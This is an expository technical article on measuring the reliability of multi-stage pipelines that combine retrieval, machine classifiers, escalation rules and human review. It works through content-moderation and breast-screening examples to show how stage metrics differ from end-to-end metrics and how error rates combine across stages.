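# Trustworthiness metrics for pipelines that combine machine classifiers with human decisions

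## The stages of a pipeline and the measures used on classifiers

A classifier is a model that gives a case a score or a label, such as marking a mammogram as probably showing a cancer or a post as breaking a rule. Developers judge classifiers by a standard set of measures, including the share of true cases found, the share of alarms that are correct, and how closely stated probabilities match actual outcomes. The textbook versions of these measures assume that the model sees and decides every case. Many working systems are instead pipelines, in which a first step selects the cases to examine, a model scores them, a rule sends some of them to people, and those people decide. Breast-screening programmes, social media platforms and companies that build on language models all run such pipelines. Because the model scores only some of the cases and makes the final decision on only some of those,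 a number that describes the model accurately can be misleading about the pipeline as a whole.

### The four stages

Retrieval comes first and takes one of two forms. Candidate retrieval selects which cases the classifier examines. Evidence retrieval selects which documents the classifier receives about a case, such as the paragraphs of a policy manual given to a language model along with a post. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a router for candidate retrieval at TikTok that compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk "seed" videos and passes on only the close matches. The router removed 97.5% of traffic before it reached the main model, though its designers concede that it can miss violations.

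At the second stage, inference, the classifier produces scores and a rule turns them into labels, so what people loosely call the classifier's error rate is the error rate of the model and the rule together. The two parts can come from different organisations. On the social network Bluesky, a commercial vision model from Hive scores each image on about a hundred visual concepts, and Bluesky's own rule engine, Automod, uses only some of those scores. A self-harm score of at least 0.96 triggers the self-harm label. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) ran a public copy of the rules, which reproduced 92.6% of a sample of Bluesky's labels. They also examined 36 unsafe image posts that the system had missed. In 22 of them, a relevant score fell between 0.55 and the threshold. In the other 14, the high scores were all on concepts that the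 rules do not use.

Escalation means sending a case to a further stage, usually a person, instead of deciding it automatically. A case may be escalated because its score is high or because the classifier is uncertain. The document classifier in *DocHRL* (2026) sends a case to a person when the entropy of its output exceeds a threshold. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over the labels. In some breast-screening designs, including those in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a case goes to a second human reader when the machine and the first reader disagree. Cases can also reach people without passing through the classifier. In Facebook's review queues, described in *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a job arises from either a classifier's flag or a user's report.

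Adjudication is the human decision on an escalated case, and it can change the results substantially. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second of two human readers with a machine for 45,602 past examinations and had pairs of readers settle the cases that needed arbitration. Before arbitration, when a recall by either the first reader or the machine counted, the process found 65.4% of cancers and correctly cleared 88.2% of healthy women. After arbitration, it found 49.2% of cancers and cleared 96.8% of healthy women. (Both shares of cancers look low because the count includes cancers that surfaced up to 39 months later.) The arbitrating readers removed most of the false alarms, but they also dismissed 93 cancers that the machine had flagged correctly.

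### How people take part

In the simplest arrangement, people check the cases the machine flags, and the machine prompts no review of the rest. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested a version of this in Scotland, with the machine as a safety net after two human readers. The machine flagged 1,345 examinations that the readers had cleared. After further review, arbiters recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer.

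In another arrangement, people decide only the cases the machine is unsure of. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, review 13 studies and call this decision-referral triage. In one of those studies, a Danish simulation, the machine cleared every examination scoring below 5, recalled every woman scoring above 9.989, and left the rest to two radiologists. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe a similar arrangement for content moderation, in which a model catches obviously prohibited posts and ambiguous ones go to a person. The machine can now produce both false positives and false negatives that nobody checks, so the error rate among the cases it decides alone (selective risk) matters in its own right.

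In other pipelines, people decide every case with advice from the machine. In screening, this advice usually takes the form of marks on the image. *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports a reader experiment in which such help raised the share of cancers found from 83% to 86% and the share of healthy women cleared from 77% to 79%. The higher figures measure the radiologist and the machine together. The machine's accuracy alone would not predict them, since a radiologist may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

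Real programmes mix these arrangements. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, in which the machine was used both to assign each examination to one or two radiologists and to help them spot cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the machine and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Because the trial compared whole pipelines, its results don't show how much of the gain came from the routing and how much from the advice. The arrangement matters. When de Vries and colleagues put one machine into 17 workflows, most of them simulated and with several different thresholds, the number of women recalled ranged from 12.2% below routine screening to 12.0% above it.

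### An example with 100,000 posts

In a small invented pipeline, used here to make the arithmetic easier to follow, 1,000 of 100,000 posts on a platform break a rule. This 1% prevalence is plausible. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimate that 0.29% of tweets on one day in 2022 were hateful, while Singh and colleagues judged 2.7% of random Bluesky posts unsafe under a much broader list of harms.

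Retrieval passes 20,000 posts to the classifier, 900 of them violations. The classifier flags 80% of the violations and 5% of the other posts, so the reviewers receive 720 + 955 = 1,675 posts. They confirm 90% of the violations they receive and wrongly confirm 5% of the other posts. A post is removed only if retrieval selects it, the classifier flags it and the reviewers confirm it.

| Stage | Posts entering | Violations entering | Violations passed on | Violations lost | Other posts passed on |
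|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 19,100 |
| Classifier | 20,000 | 900 | 720 | 180 | 955 |
| Reviewers | 1,675 | 720 | 648 | 72 | about 48 |

The platform correctly removes 648 posts and wrongly removes about 48. It misses 352 violations, of which 280 are escaped errors, meaning wrong decisions that the pipeline made automatically and that no person saw. Even if reviewers were always right, as *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes for simplicity, the platform would still find only 720 of the 1,000 violations.

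The example also relies on the simplifying assumption that the reviewers' error rates do not depend on what the classifier did. If the reviewers and the classifier tend to make errors on the same posts (conditional dependence), the 90% figure will not hold for every set of posts that the classifier might send.

### The basic measures

The first three measures come from four counts. True positives (TP) are violations that a stage marks as such, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. True negatives (TN) are harmless posts it leaves unmarked, and false positives (FP) are harmless posts it marks.

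$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Sensitivity is also called recall. The classifier in the example has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 43% (720/1,675). The whole pipeline has a sensitivity of 64.8%, a specificity of 99.95% and a precision of 93%. Both sets of figures are correct, but they cover different cases. The classifier's figures are stage measures, which cover only the cases that reach a stage. The pipeline's figures are end-to-end measures, which cover every case that enters and use the final decisions. The same distinction applies outside moderation. *A Hybrid Two-Stage Machine Learning Pipeline for Fault Detection and Classification* (2026), on power lines, reports the accuracy of its second stage on the faults that the first stage caught, and a separate end-to-end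 accuracy that counts the first stage's misses as errors.

Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier. With π for the prevalence among the cases that arrive,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{sensitivity}}{\pi\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

Retrieval raises the prevalence from 1% to 4.5%. If the same classifier ran on all 100,000 posts and kept its two rates, it would flag 800 violations and 4,950 harmless posts, for a precision of 14%. Retrieval has tripled the precision of a model that nobody touched. (In practice the two rates would shift too, since the posts that retrieval drops are probably easier than those it keeps.)

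The evaluation of *Case as Judge* (2026), a moderation system, counts each abstention as a false negative for the case's true class. This rule is sensible for a model used on its own, but in a pipeline that sends abstentions to a reviewer, it would count posts as errors even though the reviewer may classify them correctly.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

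$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+}=s^{-})$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) needs no threshold and does not change with prevalence alone. These properties make it easy to compare across studies, but they can also make it misleading. Tonneau and colleagues found that the best available models ranked tweets well, placing about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. But because only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, only about one in 22 tweets in that top slice would be hateful, and no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. They conclude that such models are suitable for ordering a queue for human reviewers but not for automatic removal.

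Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency: of cases scored 0.7, 70% are positive. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts the cases into bins by score and averages the gaps,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b-\bar{s}_b\bigr|$$

where bin *b* holds $n_b$ of the *n* cases, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of positives in it and $\bar{s}_b$ the average score. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a grouping of the cases, and the coarsest grouping, with everything in one group, demands very little. A model that gave every incoming post in the example a score of 0.01 would have a calibration error of zero and no use at all. Applied to the 20,000 posts after retrieval, the same model would be off by 3.5 percentage points.

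To measure robustness, one computes some other measure *M* under ordinary conditions *P* and under changed conditions *Q*, and reports the difference *M*(*P*) − *M*(*Q*), or the worst value over several changes. Conditions may also change unintentionally. At the Scottish site the classifier flagged 14.6% of examinations, against 13.0% in an earlier study with the same thresholds, and de Vries and colleagues suspect either natural variation or new software on the mammography machines. Even a small drift can add to the reviewers' work. If the classifier in the example began to flag 6% of harmless posts instead of 5%, the reviewers would receive 191 more posts, an increase of 11%.

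To measure group fairness, one computes one of the other measures separately for each group of people and takes the gap, for example the sensitivity for group *a* minus the sensitivity for group *b*. The choice of measure matters because groups can have equal sensitivity but unequal precision, and the choice of comparison matters too. Warren and colleagues broke their results down by age, ethnicity, deprivation and other traits and saw no notable differences, but within each subgroup they compared screening with the machine against screening without it. That comparison would not show a gap between two ethnic groups that was present in both kinds of screening. Small samples are a further difficulty, since 25 of their 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers.

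### Three questions for every measure

The value of a measure depends on which cases it is computed over. Singh and colleagues needed separate samples to measure the precision and recall of Bluesky's labelling. For precision, they checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. For recall, they read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 unsafe; Bluesky had labelled 6 of those, a recall of 22%. With so few unsafe posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 41%. The precision figure also depends on the mix of categories in the sample. The sample held nearly equal numbers of posts from nine categories of harm, but pornography, where they agreed with every label, makes up about 70% of the labels that Bluesky issues in those categories. Weighting each category by its real volume raises the precision to about 95%, which describes the average label, whereas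 83.7% describes the average category. The share of harmful posts in a sample also depends on how the posts were chosen. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gives 2.7% for random Bluesky posts and 34.6% for unlabelled posts chosen for their similarity to moderated ones.

The reviewers' workload and the classifier's precision can change when another stage changes, even if the classifier's own error rates do not. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes a screening step that decides which outputs of a language-model workflow need a second look. It uses π for the share of items with an error, *r* for the share of those that the screen escalates, and *f* for the share of acceptable items that it escalates needlessly. The escalated share is then π*r* + (1 − π)*f*, which for the example's classifier is 8.4% of 20,000 posts. Suppose the platform loosens retrieval, so that 40,000 posts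 reach the classifier, 950 of them violations. With *r* and *f* unchanged, the reviewers now receive about 2,710 posts instead of 1,675. The recall of the whole pipeline rises from 64.8% to 68.4%, but the classifier's precision falls from 43% to 28%, so someone who tracked only that precision would mistake the improvement for a fault.

The data that a pipeline produces may be enough to estimate some measures but not others. In the example, the reviewers make 1,675 decisions, which are enough to estimate the classifier's precision with some error. They confirm about 696 posts, which gives an estimate of 42% instead of the true 43%. The decisions are not enough to estimate recall, because the 280 violations that the classifier missed are among the 98,325 posts that no human labeled. A random sample of 1,000 of those posts would contain about three violations.

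## Retrieval: what it discards and what evidence it passes on

If candidate retrieval drops a post that violates policy, the pipeline is certain to miss the violation, because no later stage can act on the post. When evidence retrieval fetches the wrong paragraph of the policy manual, the classifier still scores the post and the pipeline still reaches a decision, which may be right by luck or because the classifier had already learned the rule. The harm from bad evidence therefore depends on how much of the error later stages can detect and correct.

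### Cases that never reach the classifier

The recall of candidate retrieval is a ceiling on the recall of everything after it. *LUCid* (2026), which deals with searching a user's past sessions with an assistant, sets out the argument for a two-step search. One model returns *k* candidates, and another (a reranker) keeps the best *m* of them. If $R$ is the set of relevant items, $Z_k$ the candidates and $Z_m$ the ones that the reranker keeps, then $Z_m$ lies inside $Z_k$, and so

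$$|R\cap Z_m|\le |R\cap Z_k|$$

Dividing both sides by the size of $R$ turns the counts into recall. The same reasoning covers any stage that can only remove cases. In the example of 100,000 posts, retrieval passes on 900 of the 1,000 violations, so even a perfect classifier followed by perfect reviewers would find only 90% of them. This limit applies to cases that cannot reach reviewers another way. Facebook's review queues also take user reports, so a person may still see a post that no model selected.

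Measures of the later stages can't show how many violations retrieval has missed. Suppose a faulty update makes the router drop half of the posts it used to pass on, violations and harmless posts alike. The classifier now receives 450 violations and 9,550 other posts. Its sensitivity is still 80%, its specificity 95% and its precision 43%, and the reviewers still confirm 90% of the violations they see. But the platform removes 324 of the 1,000 violations instead of 648. The only visible sign is that the review queue is half as long, which a manager could mistake for an improvement. To measure the loss, the platform has to label a sample of the posts that retrieval discarded.

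*Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) tests a system that picks a suitable tool for each query from a registry that may hold thousands. A search step narrows the registry to 15 candidates, and a language model ranks them. The ranking step held up fairly well as the registry grew, with its accuracy falling from 85% to 70% on queries where the right tool was among the 15. But the right tool was among the 15 for only about 56% of queries, so the whole system chose correctly about 39% of the time (0.56 × 0.70). Better retrieval doesn't guarantee better final choices. Another retriever raised the share of queries with the right tool in the top 15 by 6.9 percentage points, but the share with the right tool in first place did not rise to match. The next stage may fail on the extra cases that a better retriever finds.

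### How filtering changes the classifier's scores

Retrieval also changes the scores of a classifier that nobody has touched. Because AUROC averages over pairs of cases, the overall figure is a weighted mean of the figures against each kind of negative,

$$\text{AUROC}=\sum_j w_j\,\text{AUROC}_j$$

where $w_j$ is the share of negatives that are of kind *j*. Suppose 90% of harmless posts are easy, such as holiday photographs, and the classifier always ranks them below the violations (AUROC 1.0). The other 10% are hard, such as news reports that quote a slur, and against these it does little better than chance (0.6). Its overall AUROC is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. If retrieval removes the easy posts, the same model with the same scores has an AUROC of 0.60.

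The other measures change by different amounts. The table below again starts from 100,000 posts with 1,000 violations, but here retrieval removes all 89,100 easy posts and nothing else. At its threshold, the classifier catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 70% of the hard posts and none of the easy ones.

| Measure | Classifier on all 100,000 posts | Classifier on the 10,900 posts after retrieval |
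|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1% | 9.2% |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 93% | 30% |
| Precision | 10.3% | 10.3% |

Prevalence has risen ninefold but precision hasn't changed, because the classifier would not have flagged the posts that retrieval removed. Retrieval tripled precision in the original example only because we assumed that the discarded posts would have drawn false alarms as often as the rest. Real filters presumably fall between these two cases. Retrieval raises precision by removing posts that the classifier would have flagged by mistake. If it only removes posts that the classifier would easily have rejected, it saves computing time but doesn't help the reviewers.

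Filtering can also raise the classifier's measured sensitivity if retrieval loses the harder violations. A router that selects videos similar to known bad ones will tend to miss new kinds of violation, which the classifier would probably also miss more often. If the classifier would have caught only 30 of the 100 violations that retrieval lost in the original example, its sensitivity over all 1,000 would be 75%, lower than the 80% measured after retrieval.

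Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades and call it the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, note that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. Retrieval moves a classifier towards higher prevalence instead, and the fall in specificity in the table fits the pattern. The effect comes from the mix of cases. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* explains that specificity depends on which other conditions people without the disease have, and sensitivity on how severe the disease is in those who have it.

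An earlier selection step can produce the effect in medicine too. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that local referral practices can remove cases and narrow the range of patients, so an accuracy estimate then applies to that narrower group. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied 1,781 women who had a cervical smear. A separate test for human papillomavirus was among the factors that affected the smear's sensitivity or specificity. Using the virus test to decide who has a smear would therefore change the smear's apparent accuracy.

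A vendor who reports an AUROC of 0.96 on unfiltered posts and a platform that measures 0.60 on its own queue may both be right. A fair comparison of two classifiers needs the same retrieved cases for both. When retrieval changes, the classifier's performance, including its calibration, needs to be measured again.

### Evaluating evidence retrieval in order

Many language-model pipelines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents and the model uses them to answer. A wrong answer may come from the search or from the model, so developers often evaluate the steps in order. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes this practice in a system for a large client, where a router sent each query to one or more specialist agents. The engineers first checked the routing against experts' labels.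 If a query was routed correctly, they compared the retrieved documents and passages with the ones that experts had chosen, and then scored the answer. A misrouted query therefore lowered only the router's score, not the search step's. By working on the most damaging routing errors, the team raised routing accuracy from the 70% range to the high 80s.

However, every score after the first leaves out the earlier failures. Suppose routing is right for 85% of queries, retrieval for 90% of those, and the answer for 90% of those that remain. Every score on the dashboard is at least 85%, but only 69% of queries pass all three steps. Multiplying the scores gives the correct total here because each one covers exactly the queries that passed the previous step. *CornViT* (2026), on a three-stage system for sorting corn kernels, multiplies three separate accuracies to get about 80%. That product assumes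 independent errors, and the paper leaves the direct end-to-end test for later work.

Conditional scores can also fall when the system improves. Suppose a router improves from 70% to 88% correct. Retrieval succeeds on 90% of the queries that the old router sent to the right place, but on only 60% of the additional queries that the new router gets right, which are harder. The retrieval score, measured only on correctly routed queries, drops from 90% to 84%, while the share of all queries that get the right documents rises from 63% to 74%. A team that looked only at the retrieval score would look for a fault that doesn't exist.

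A stage can pass its own test without giving the next stage what it needs. The system in *Show Me the Answer* (2026) locates the part of a dashboard image that answers a question. One model draws a box around a region, and another searches the cropped image for the exact target. The box was correct in 376 of 414 cases (91%), but the pipeline succeeded in only 240 (58%). In 135 of the failures, the second model would have failed even with a perfect crop. In another 15, both models passed their individual tests, but the pipeline failed because the crop cut off the target. The test for the box was too lenient to catch this, because it only required enough overlap with the right region.

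In the same experiment, 14 of the 38 cases with a wrong box still ended in a correct result, so retrieval accuracy isn't a strict ceiling on the pipeline's accuracy. A language model may likewise answer correctly from memory when its search has failed. An end-to-end score counts these cases as successes. An evaluation that stops at the first failed step leaves them out, so it can understate the pipeline's accuracy as well as hide its losses.

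### Tracing an error to its stage

A simple rule will assign most errors to a cause if someone has already marked the evidence that each answer needs. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) uses such a rule to label training data. The rule labels the fault as external to the model if the search missed necessary evidence, and as a reasoning fault if the evidence was sufficient but the answer was wrong. Errors are harder to diagnose in pipelines with more stages.

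*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) tested an automatic method for tracing errors to the stage that caused them. The pipeline cut documents into chunks, retrieved some of the chunks, reranked them, and gave the best to a language model. The method works backwards through these stages. If the model received enough of the relevant chunks, the method attributes the error to the model. If the reranker discarded relevant chunks, it attributes the error to the reranker, and otherwise it decides between retrieval and chunking. On 377 errors that the researchers had labelled by hand, the method matched the human label for the stage in 57.8% of cases and for the specific type of error in 40.3%. Attributing every error to retrieval would have matched the human label for the stage in 43% of cases. The method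 attributed 122 errors to the language model, compared with 93 in the human labels.

The diagnosis was rough but useful. Leung and colleagues split documents differently and passed more chunks to the model, and the number of wrong answers on one set of questions fell from 832 to 534. The language model's share of the errors rose from 33% to 54%, although the model was unchanged and its number of errors barely moved (272 before, 288 after). A stage's share of the errors therefore depends on the other stages' errors as well as its own.

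The share of failures caused by retrieval also depends on the task. In *FAIR-RAG* (2025), retrieval caused 32.5% of failures overall and the final answering step 31.0%, but on a set of simple factual questions retrieval caused 47%. On questions that required several linked facts, more of the failures came from reasoning. The share measured in one product is therefore a poor guide to the share in another.

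Diagnosis becomes harder still when the model searches several times and bases each search on earlier results. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults such as empty or irrelevant search results at a known step and let the system continue. Only 100 of the 584 planted faults led to a wrong answer, since later searches often compensated for them. The researchers then tested whether several diagnostic methods could identify the faulty step in those 100 failures. For faults in the second or third search, no method was right more than 48% of the time, even though the main methods were given the correct answer to the question. One method found 91% of the faults in the first search, but only because it picked the first search in 96 of the 100 failures. The samples for the later searches are small (36 and 21 failures), and they come from one model on one set of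 questions.

An example from Pothuru and colleagues shows how hard it can be to identify the faulty stage of a pipeline. The question concerned the president of a country that had set up a truth commission with Indonesia. They replaced "East Timor" with a person's name in the results of the second search, and the system eventually replied that the president's name was not available. Of five diagnostic methods, two located the fault in the first search, one in the third, one in the writing of the answer, and one, correctly, in the second. Part of the difficulty is that "the faulty stage" can mean either the stage where the fault began or the stage where a repair would fix the answer, and these differ once later searches have built on a bad result.

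### Faults that start upstream

Robustness tests usually alter the classifier's input and record how far its accuracy falls. In a pipeline, such a test can miss most of the damage. Suppose users start misspelling slurs to avoid detection. Testers misspell the words in posts that have already passed retrieval and find that the classifier's sensitivity drops from 80% to 76%. But the misspellings also make posts look less like the known violations that the router searches for, so retrieval recall drops from 90% to 60%. If reviewers confirm 90% of violations, the recall of the whole pipeline falls by about 24 points, from 64.8% to 41.0%, but the test records only the classifier's 4-point drop. Such a test also misses faults in evidence retrieval. If an old version of a rule gets into the policy index, every reviewer who relies on the retrieved text may make the same mistake, even though the posts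 are unchanged.

Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, prepared four versions of the evidence for each of 60 cases based on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: clean, compressed with some loss of detail, with parts missing, and with conflicting material added. The language model GLM-5.2 acted as decision-maker, auditor and escalation stage. Of 720 planned calls, 713 produced usable records. Rahman tracked whether each output was well formed (software could read it and find the required fields) and whether the stage had succeeded.

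| Evidence | Well-formed outputs, range over the three stages | Successful stages | Audits that detected a problem | Escalations that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42–52% | 42–52% | | |
| Compressed | 72–85% | 0% | 48 of 48 | 0 of 43 |
| Parts missing | 53–68% | 0% | 41 of 41 | 0 of 32 |
| Conflicting | 63–88% | 0% | 52 of 52 | 0 of 37 |

The last two columns count only well-formed outputs. Judged by format alone, the pipeline appeared to improve when its evidence was damaged, although the improvement was small enough to be chance when parts of the evidence were missing. The audit detected every degradation but the escalation stage repaired none, so a high detection rate did not show that the pipeline could recover.

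The experiment is weak support for any more general claim. It has one author, one model and one run, and the model itself reported whether each stage had succeeded. All 85 well-formed outputs on clean evidence counted as successes and none of the 385 on damaged evidence did, which is a suspiciously clean split. The success field may have recorded whether the model detected a flaw in the evidence more than the quality of its work, in which case a sensible refusal to decide would count as a failure. The detection rate would be more informative alongside a false-alarm rate on clean evidence, since an auditor that always reported a problem would also score 100%. "Escalation" was another call to the same model, and Rahman did not test whether a person or a fresh search would have recovered any of the cases.

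Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, offer a likely reason for the lack of recovery. They split 120 arithmetic problems into four stages, each of which saw only the previous stage's output, and inserted a wrong value at the first stage. On three of four language models, accuracy fell to between 23% and 37% of its level without the fault. When the researchers also showed the original problem to the later stages, accuracy recovered to around 70% of the fault-free level. On the fourth model, the fault did not detectably lower accuracy. In a further exploratory test, an added inspector that couldn't see the original problem changed no answers on two of the models. Arithmetic is very different from content moderation, but a human reviewer who sees only the model's summary and the paragraph it retrieved probably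 also has little chance of noticing that the paragraph was the wrong one.

Planted faults show which faults a pipeline can withstand, but not how often they occur. To find out, researchers can rerun the system after its data has changed naturally. *Still Fresh?* (2026) did this for retrieval alone, using questions about LangChain, a library for building software on language models. In a later snapshot of the code and documentation, 202 of 203 questions still had supporting documents, and the ranking of retrieval systems hardly changed. It helped that much of the code had moved to other projects in the collection. On Wikipedia, the correct answers may change as well as the documents.

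Language models often give different answers to the same question on the same day, so *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) measures how often answers change when the document collection grows and subtracts how often they change between repeated runs on the same collection. Without the subtraction, ordinary randomness would be mistaken for sensitivity to the documents.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested more of a pipeline under natural change. Their system judges whether answers to factual questions are correct. If the model is confident, it gives a verdict at once. Otherwise it searches the web and judges again, and it abstains if it is still unsure. They set the two confidence thresholds to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts (the selective risk) below a chosen target. About three months later, they repeated the searches for 2,000 questions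 from each of two question sets and kept the old thresholds. Many of the web pages had changed. Ignoring order, the old and new top-three results had an average overlap of only 0.47 on one set and 0.40 on the other, where 1 means the same pages.

The verdicts hardly got worse. On the harder question set, with a target of 20%, the selective risk stayed at 18% and the automated share fell from 74% to 72%. Retrieval mattered a great deal in this test, because without it the model could have decided only 5% of those cases. The result is reassuring only about drift in which the web pages change but the questions and their correct answers stay the same. The test covered one pairing of models, and although Badshah and colleagues mark the abstentions for human review, no person reviewed them.

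## How error rates combine across stages

In the example of 100,000 posts, the classifier flags 80% of the violations that retrieval passes on, and the reviewers confirm 90% of those, so the platform removes 72% of the retrieved violations. Multiplying the two rates is exact here because the 90% is the reviewers' rate on flagged violations only. But teams often test the classifier on one labelled set and the reviewers on another. Multiplying then gives the right answer only if the two stages make their errors independently.

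### Three rules for combining two decisions

Most medical diagnoses take more than one test, so medical statisticians have worked out how the tests' error rates combine. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes three simple rules for two tests. In the formulas below, $Se_1$ and $Sp_1$ are the sensitivity and specificity of the first stage, and $Se_2$ and $Sp_2$ are those of the second. All four are calculated over every post that retrieval passes on, including posts that the second stage would not normally receive.

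The example pipeline follows the both-positive rule, removing a post only if the classifier flags it and the reviewers confirm it. A violation has to get a positive result twice, and a harmless post comes down only if both stages are wrong about it. If the errors are independent,

$$Se_{\text{both}}=Se_1\,Se_2\qquad Sp_{\text{both}}=1-(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)$$

Suppose a pipeline counts a post as a violation only if both the classifier and a human reviewer flag it, and their errors are independent. If the classifier's sensitivity is 80%, the reviewer's is 90%, and both have a specificity of 95%, the combined sensitivity is 72% and the combined specificity is 99.75%. Reviewing posts that the classifier did not flag would not change any outcome under this rule, so pipelines skip that step to save money.

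Under the either-positive rule, one positive result is enough, as in Warren and colleagues' breast-screening study before arbitration. The pipeline now misses a violation only if both stages miss it, but a harmless post has to get past both:

$$Se_{\text{either}}=1-(1-Se_1)(1-Se_2)\qquad Sp_{\text{either}}=Sp_1\,Sp_2$$

The same two stages would now catch 98% of violations and clear only 90.25% of harmless posts.

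The last rule uses the second test only when the first gives an unclear result. Fanshawe and colleagues describe it in words, and the formulas follow directly. Let $a$ be the share of violations that the classifier removes outright and $u_+$ the share it is unsure of. Let $b$ be the share of harmless posts that it clears outright and $u_-$ the share it is unsure of. If the reviewers have sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$ on the unclear posts, then

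$$Se=a+u_+\,s\qquad Sp=b+u_-\,t$$

Suppose the classifier removes 50% of violations, clears 10% and sends 40% to human reviewers. It clears 90% of harmless posts, removes 2% and sends 8% to the reviewers. The reviewers are right about 90% of all violations and 95% of all harmless posts. If they are equally accurate on the posts the classifier sends them, the pipeline's sensitivity is 86% and its specificity is 97.6%.

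But posts that confuse a classifier probably confuse people too. Reviewers who recognise 90% of all violations could be recognising only 75% of the unclear ones, if they recognise all the others. The pipeline's sensitivity would then be 80%. Similarly, reviewers who are right about 95% of all harmless posts could be right about only 37.5% of the unclear ones. That would lower the pipeline's specificity to 93% and nearly triple the number of harmless posts it removes. When the same posts are difficult for both stages, this rule loses both sensitivity and specificity.

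### What overlapping errors do to each rule

For the other two rules, a covariance term measures how far the two stages tend to be right and wrong about the same cases. There is one for violations and one for harmless posts:

$$c_+=\Pr(\text{both positive}\mid\text{violation})-Se_1Se_2$$

$$c_-=\Pr(\text{both negative}\mid\text{harmless})-Sp_1Sp_2$$

Both are zero if the errors are independent, and positive if the errors coincide more often than chance would produce. The general formulas are:

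| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | $Se_1Se_2+c_+$ | $1-(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)-c_-$ |
| Either positive | $1-(1-Se_1)(1-Se_2)-c_+$ | $Sp_1Sp_2+c_-$ |

The signs differ because one miss loses a violation under the both-positive rule, while the either-positive rule loses it only if both stages miss it. Misses that fall on the same violation therefore do less damage than separate misses under the first rule, and more under the second. The effects are reversed for false alarms. Gardner, Stryhn and colleagues (2000) point out in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* that positive dependence lowers the sensitivity of the either-positive rule and the specificity of the both-positive rule, which are the qualities people choose those rules for. A platform that adds human review to cut false alarms will cut fewer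 than it expects if reviewers and the classifier wrongly flag the same posts.

The accuracy of each stage limits how large the covariance can be. Two stages can't both catch more violations than the weaker one catches alone, and if their sensitivities add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable:

$$\max(0,\;Se_1+Se_2-1)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{both positive}\mid\text{violation})\;\le\;\min(Se_1,\,Se_2)$$

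Subtracting $Se_1Se_2$ throughout gives the limits on the covariance,

$$\max\{-Se_1Se_2,\;-(1-Se_1)(1-Se_2)\}\;\le\;c_+\;\le\;\min(Se_1,Se_2)-Se_1Se_2$$

and the same limits hold for $c_-$ with specificities in place of sensitivities. Researchers often report a correlation instead, which is the covariance divided by $\sqrt{Se_1(1-Se_1)Se_2(1-Se_2)}$, or by the matching expression in specificities. (The appendix to Fanshawe and colleagues' review prints the correlation for diseased patients in its specificity formula, where it must mean the one for healthy patients.)

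epiR's *Sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests interpreted in series or parallel*, a help page for a statistics package, works through two tests for infectious salmon anaemia. Among 176 infected fish, one test caught 78.4% and the other 92.6%. If their errors were independent, both tests would miss about three fish. They actually missed nine, so the either-positive rule finds 94.9% of infected fish instead of 98.4%.

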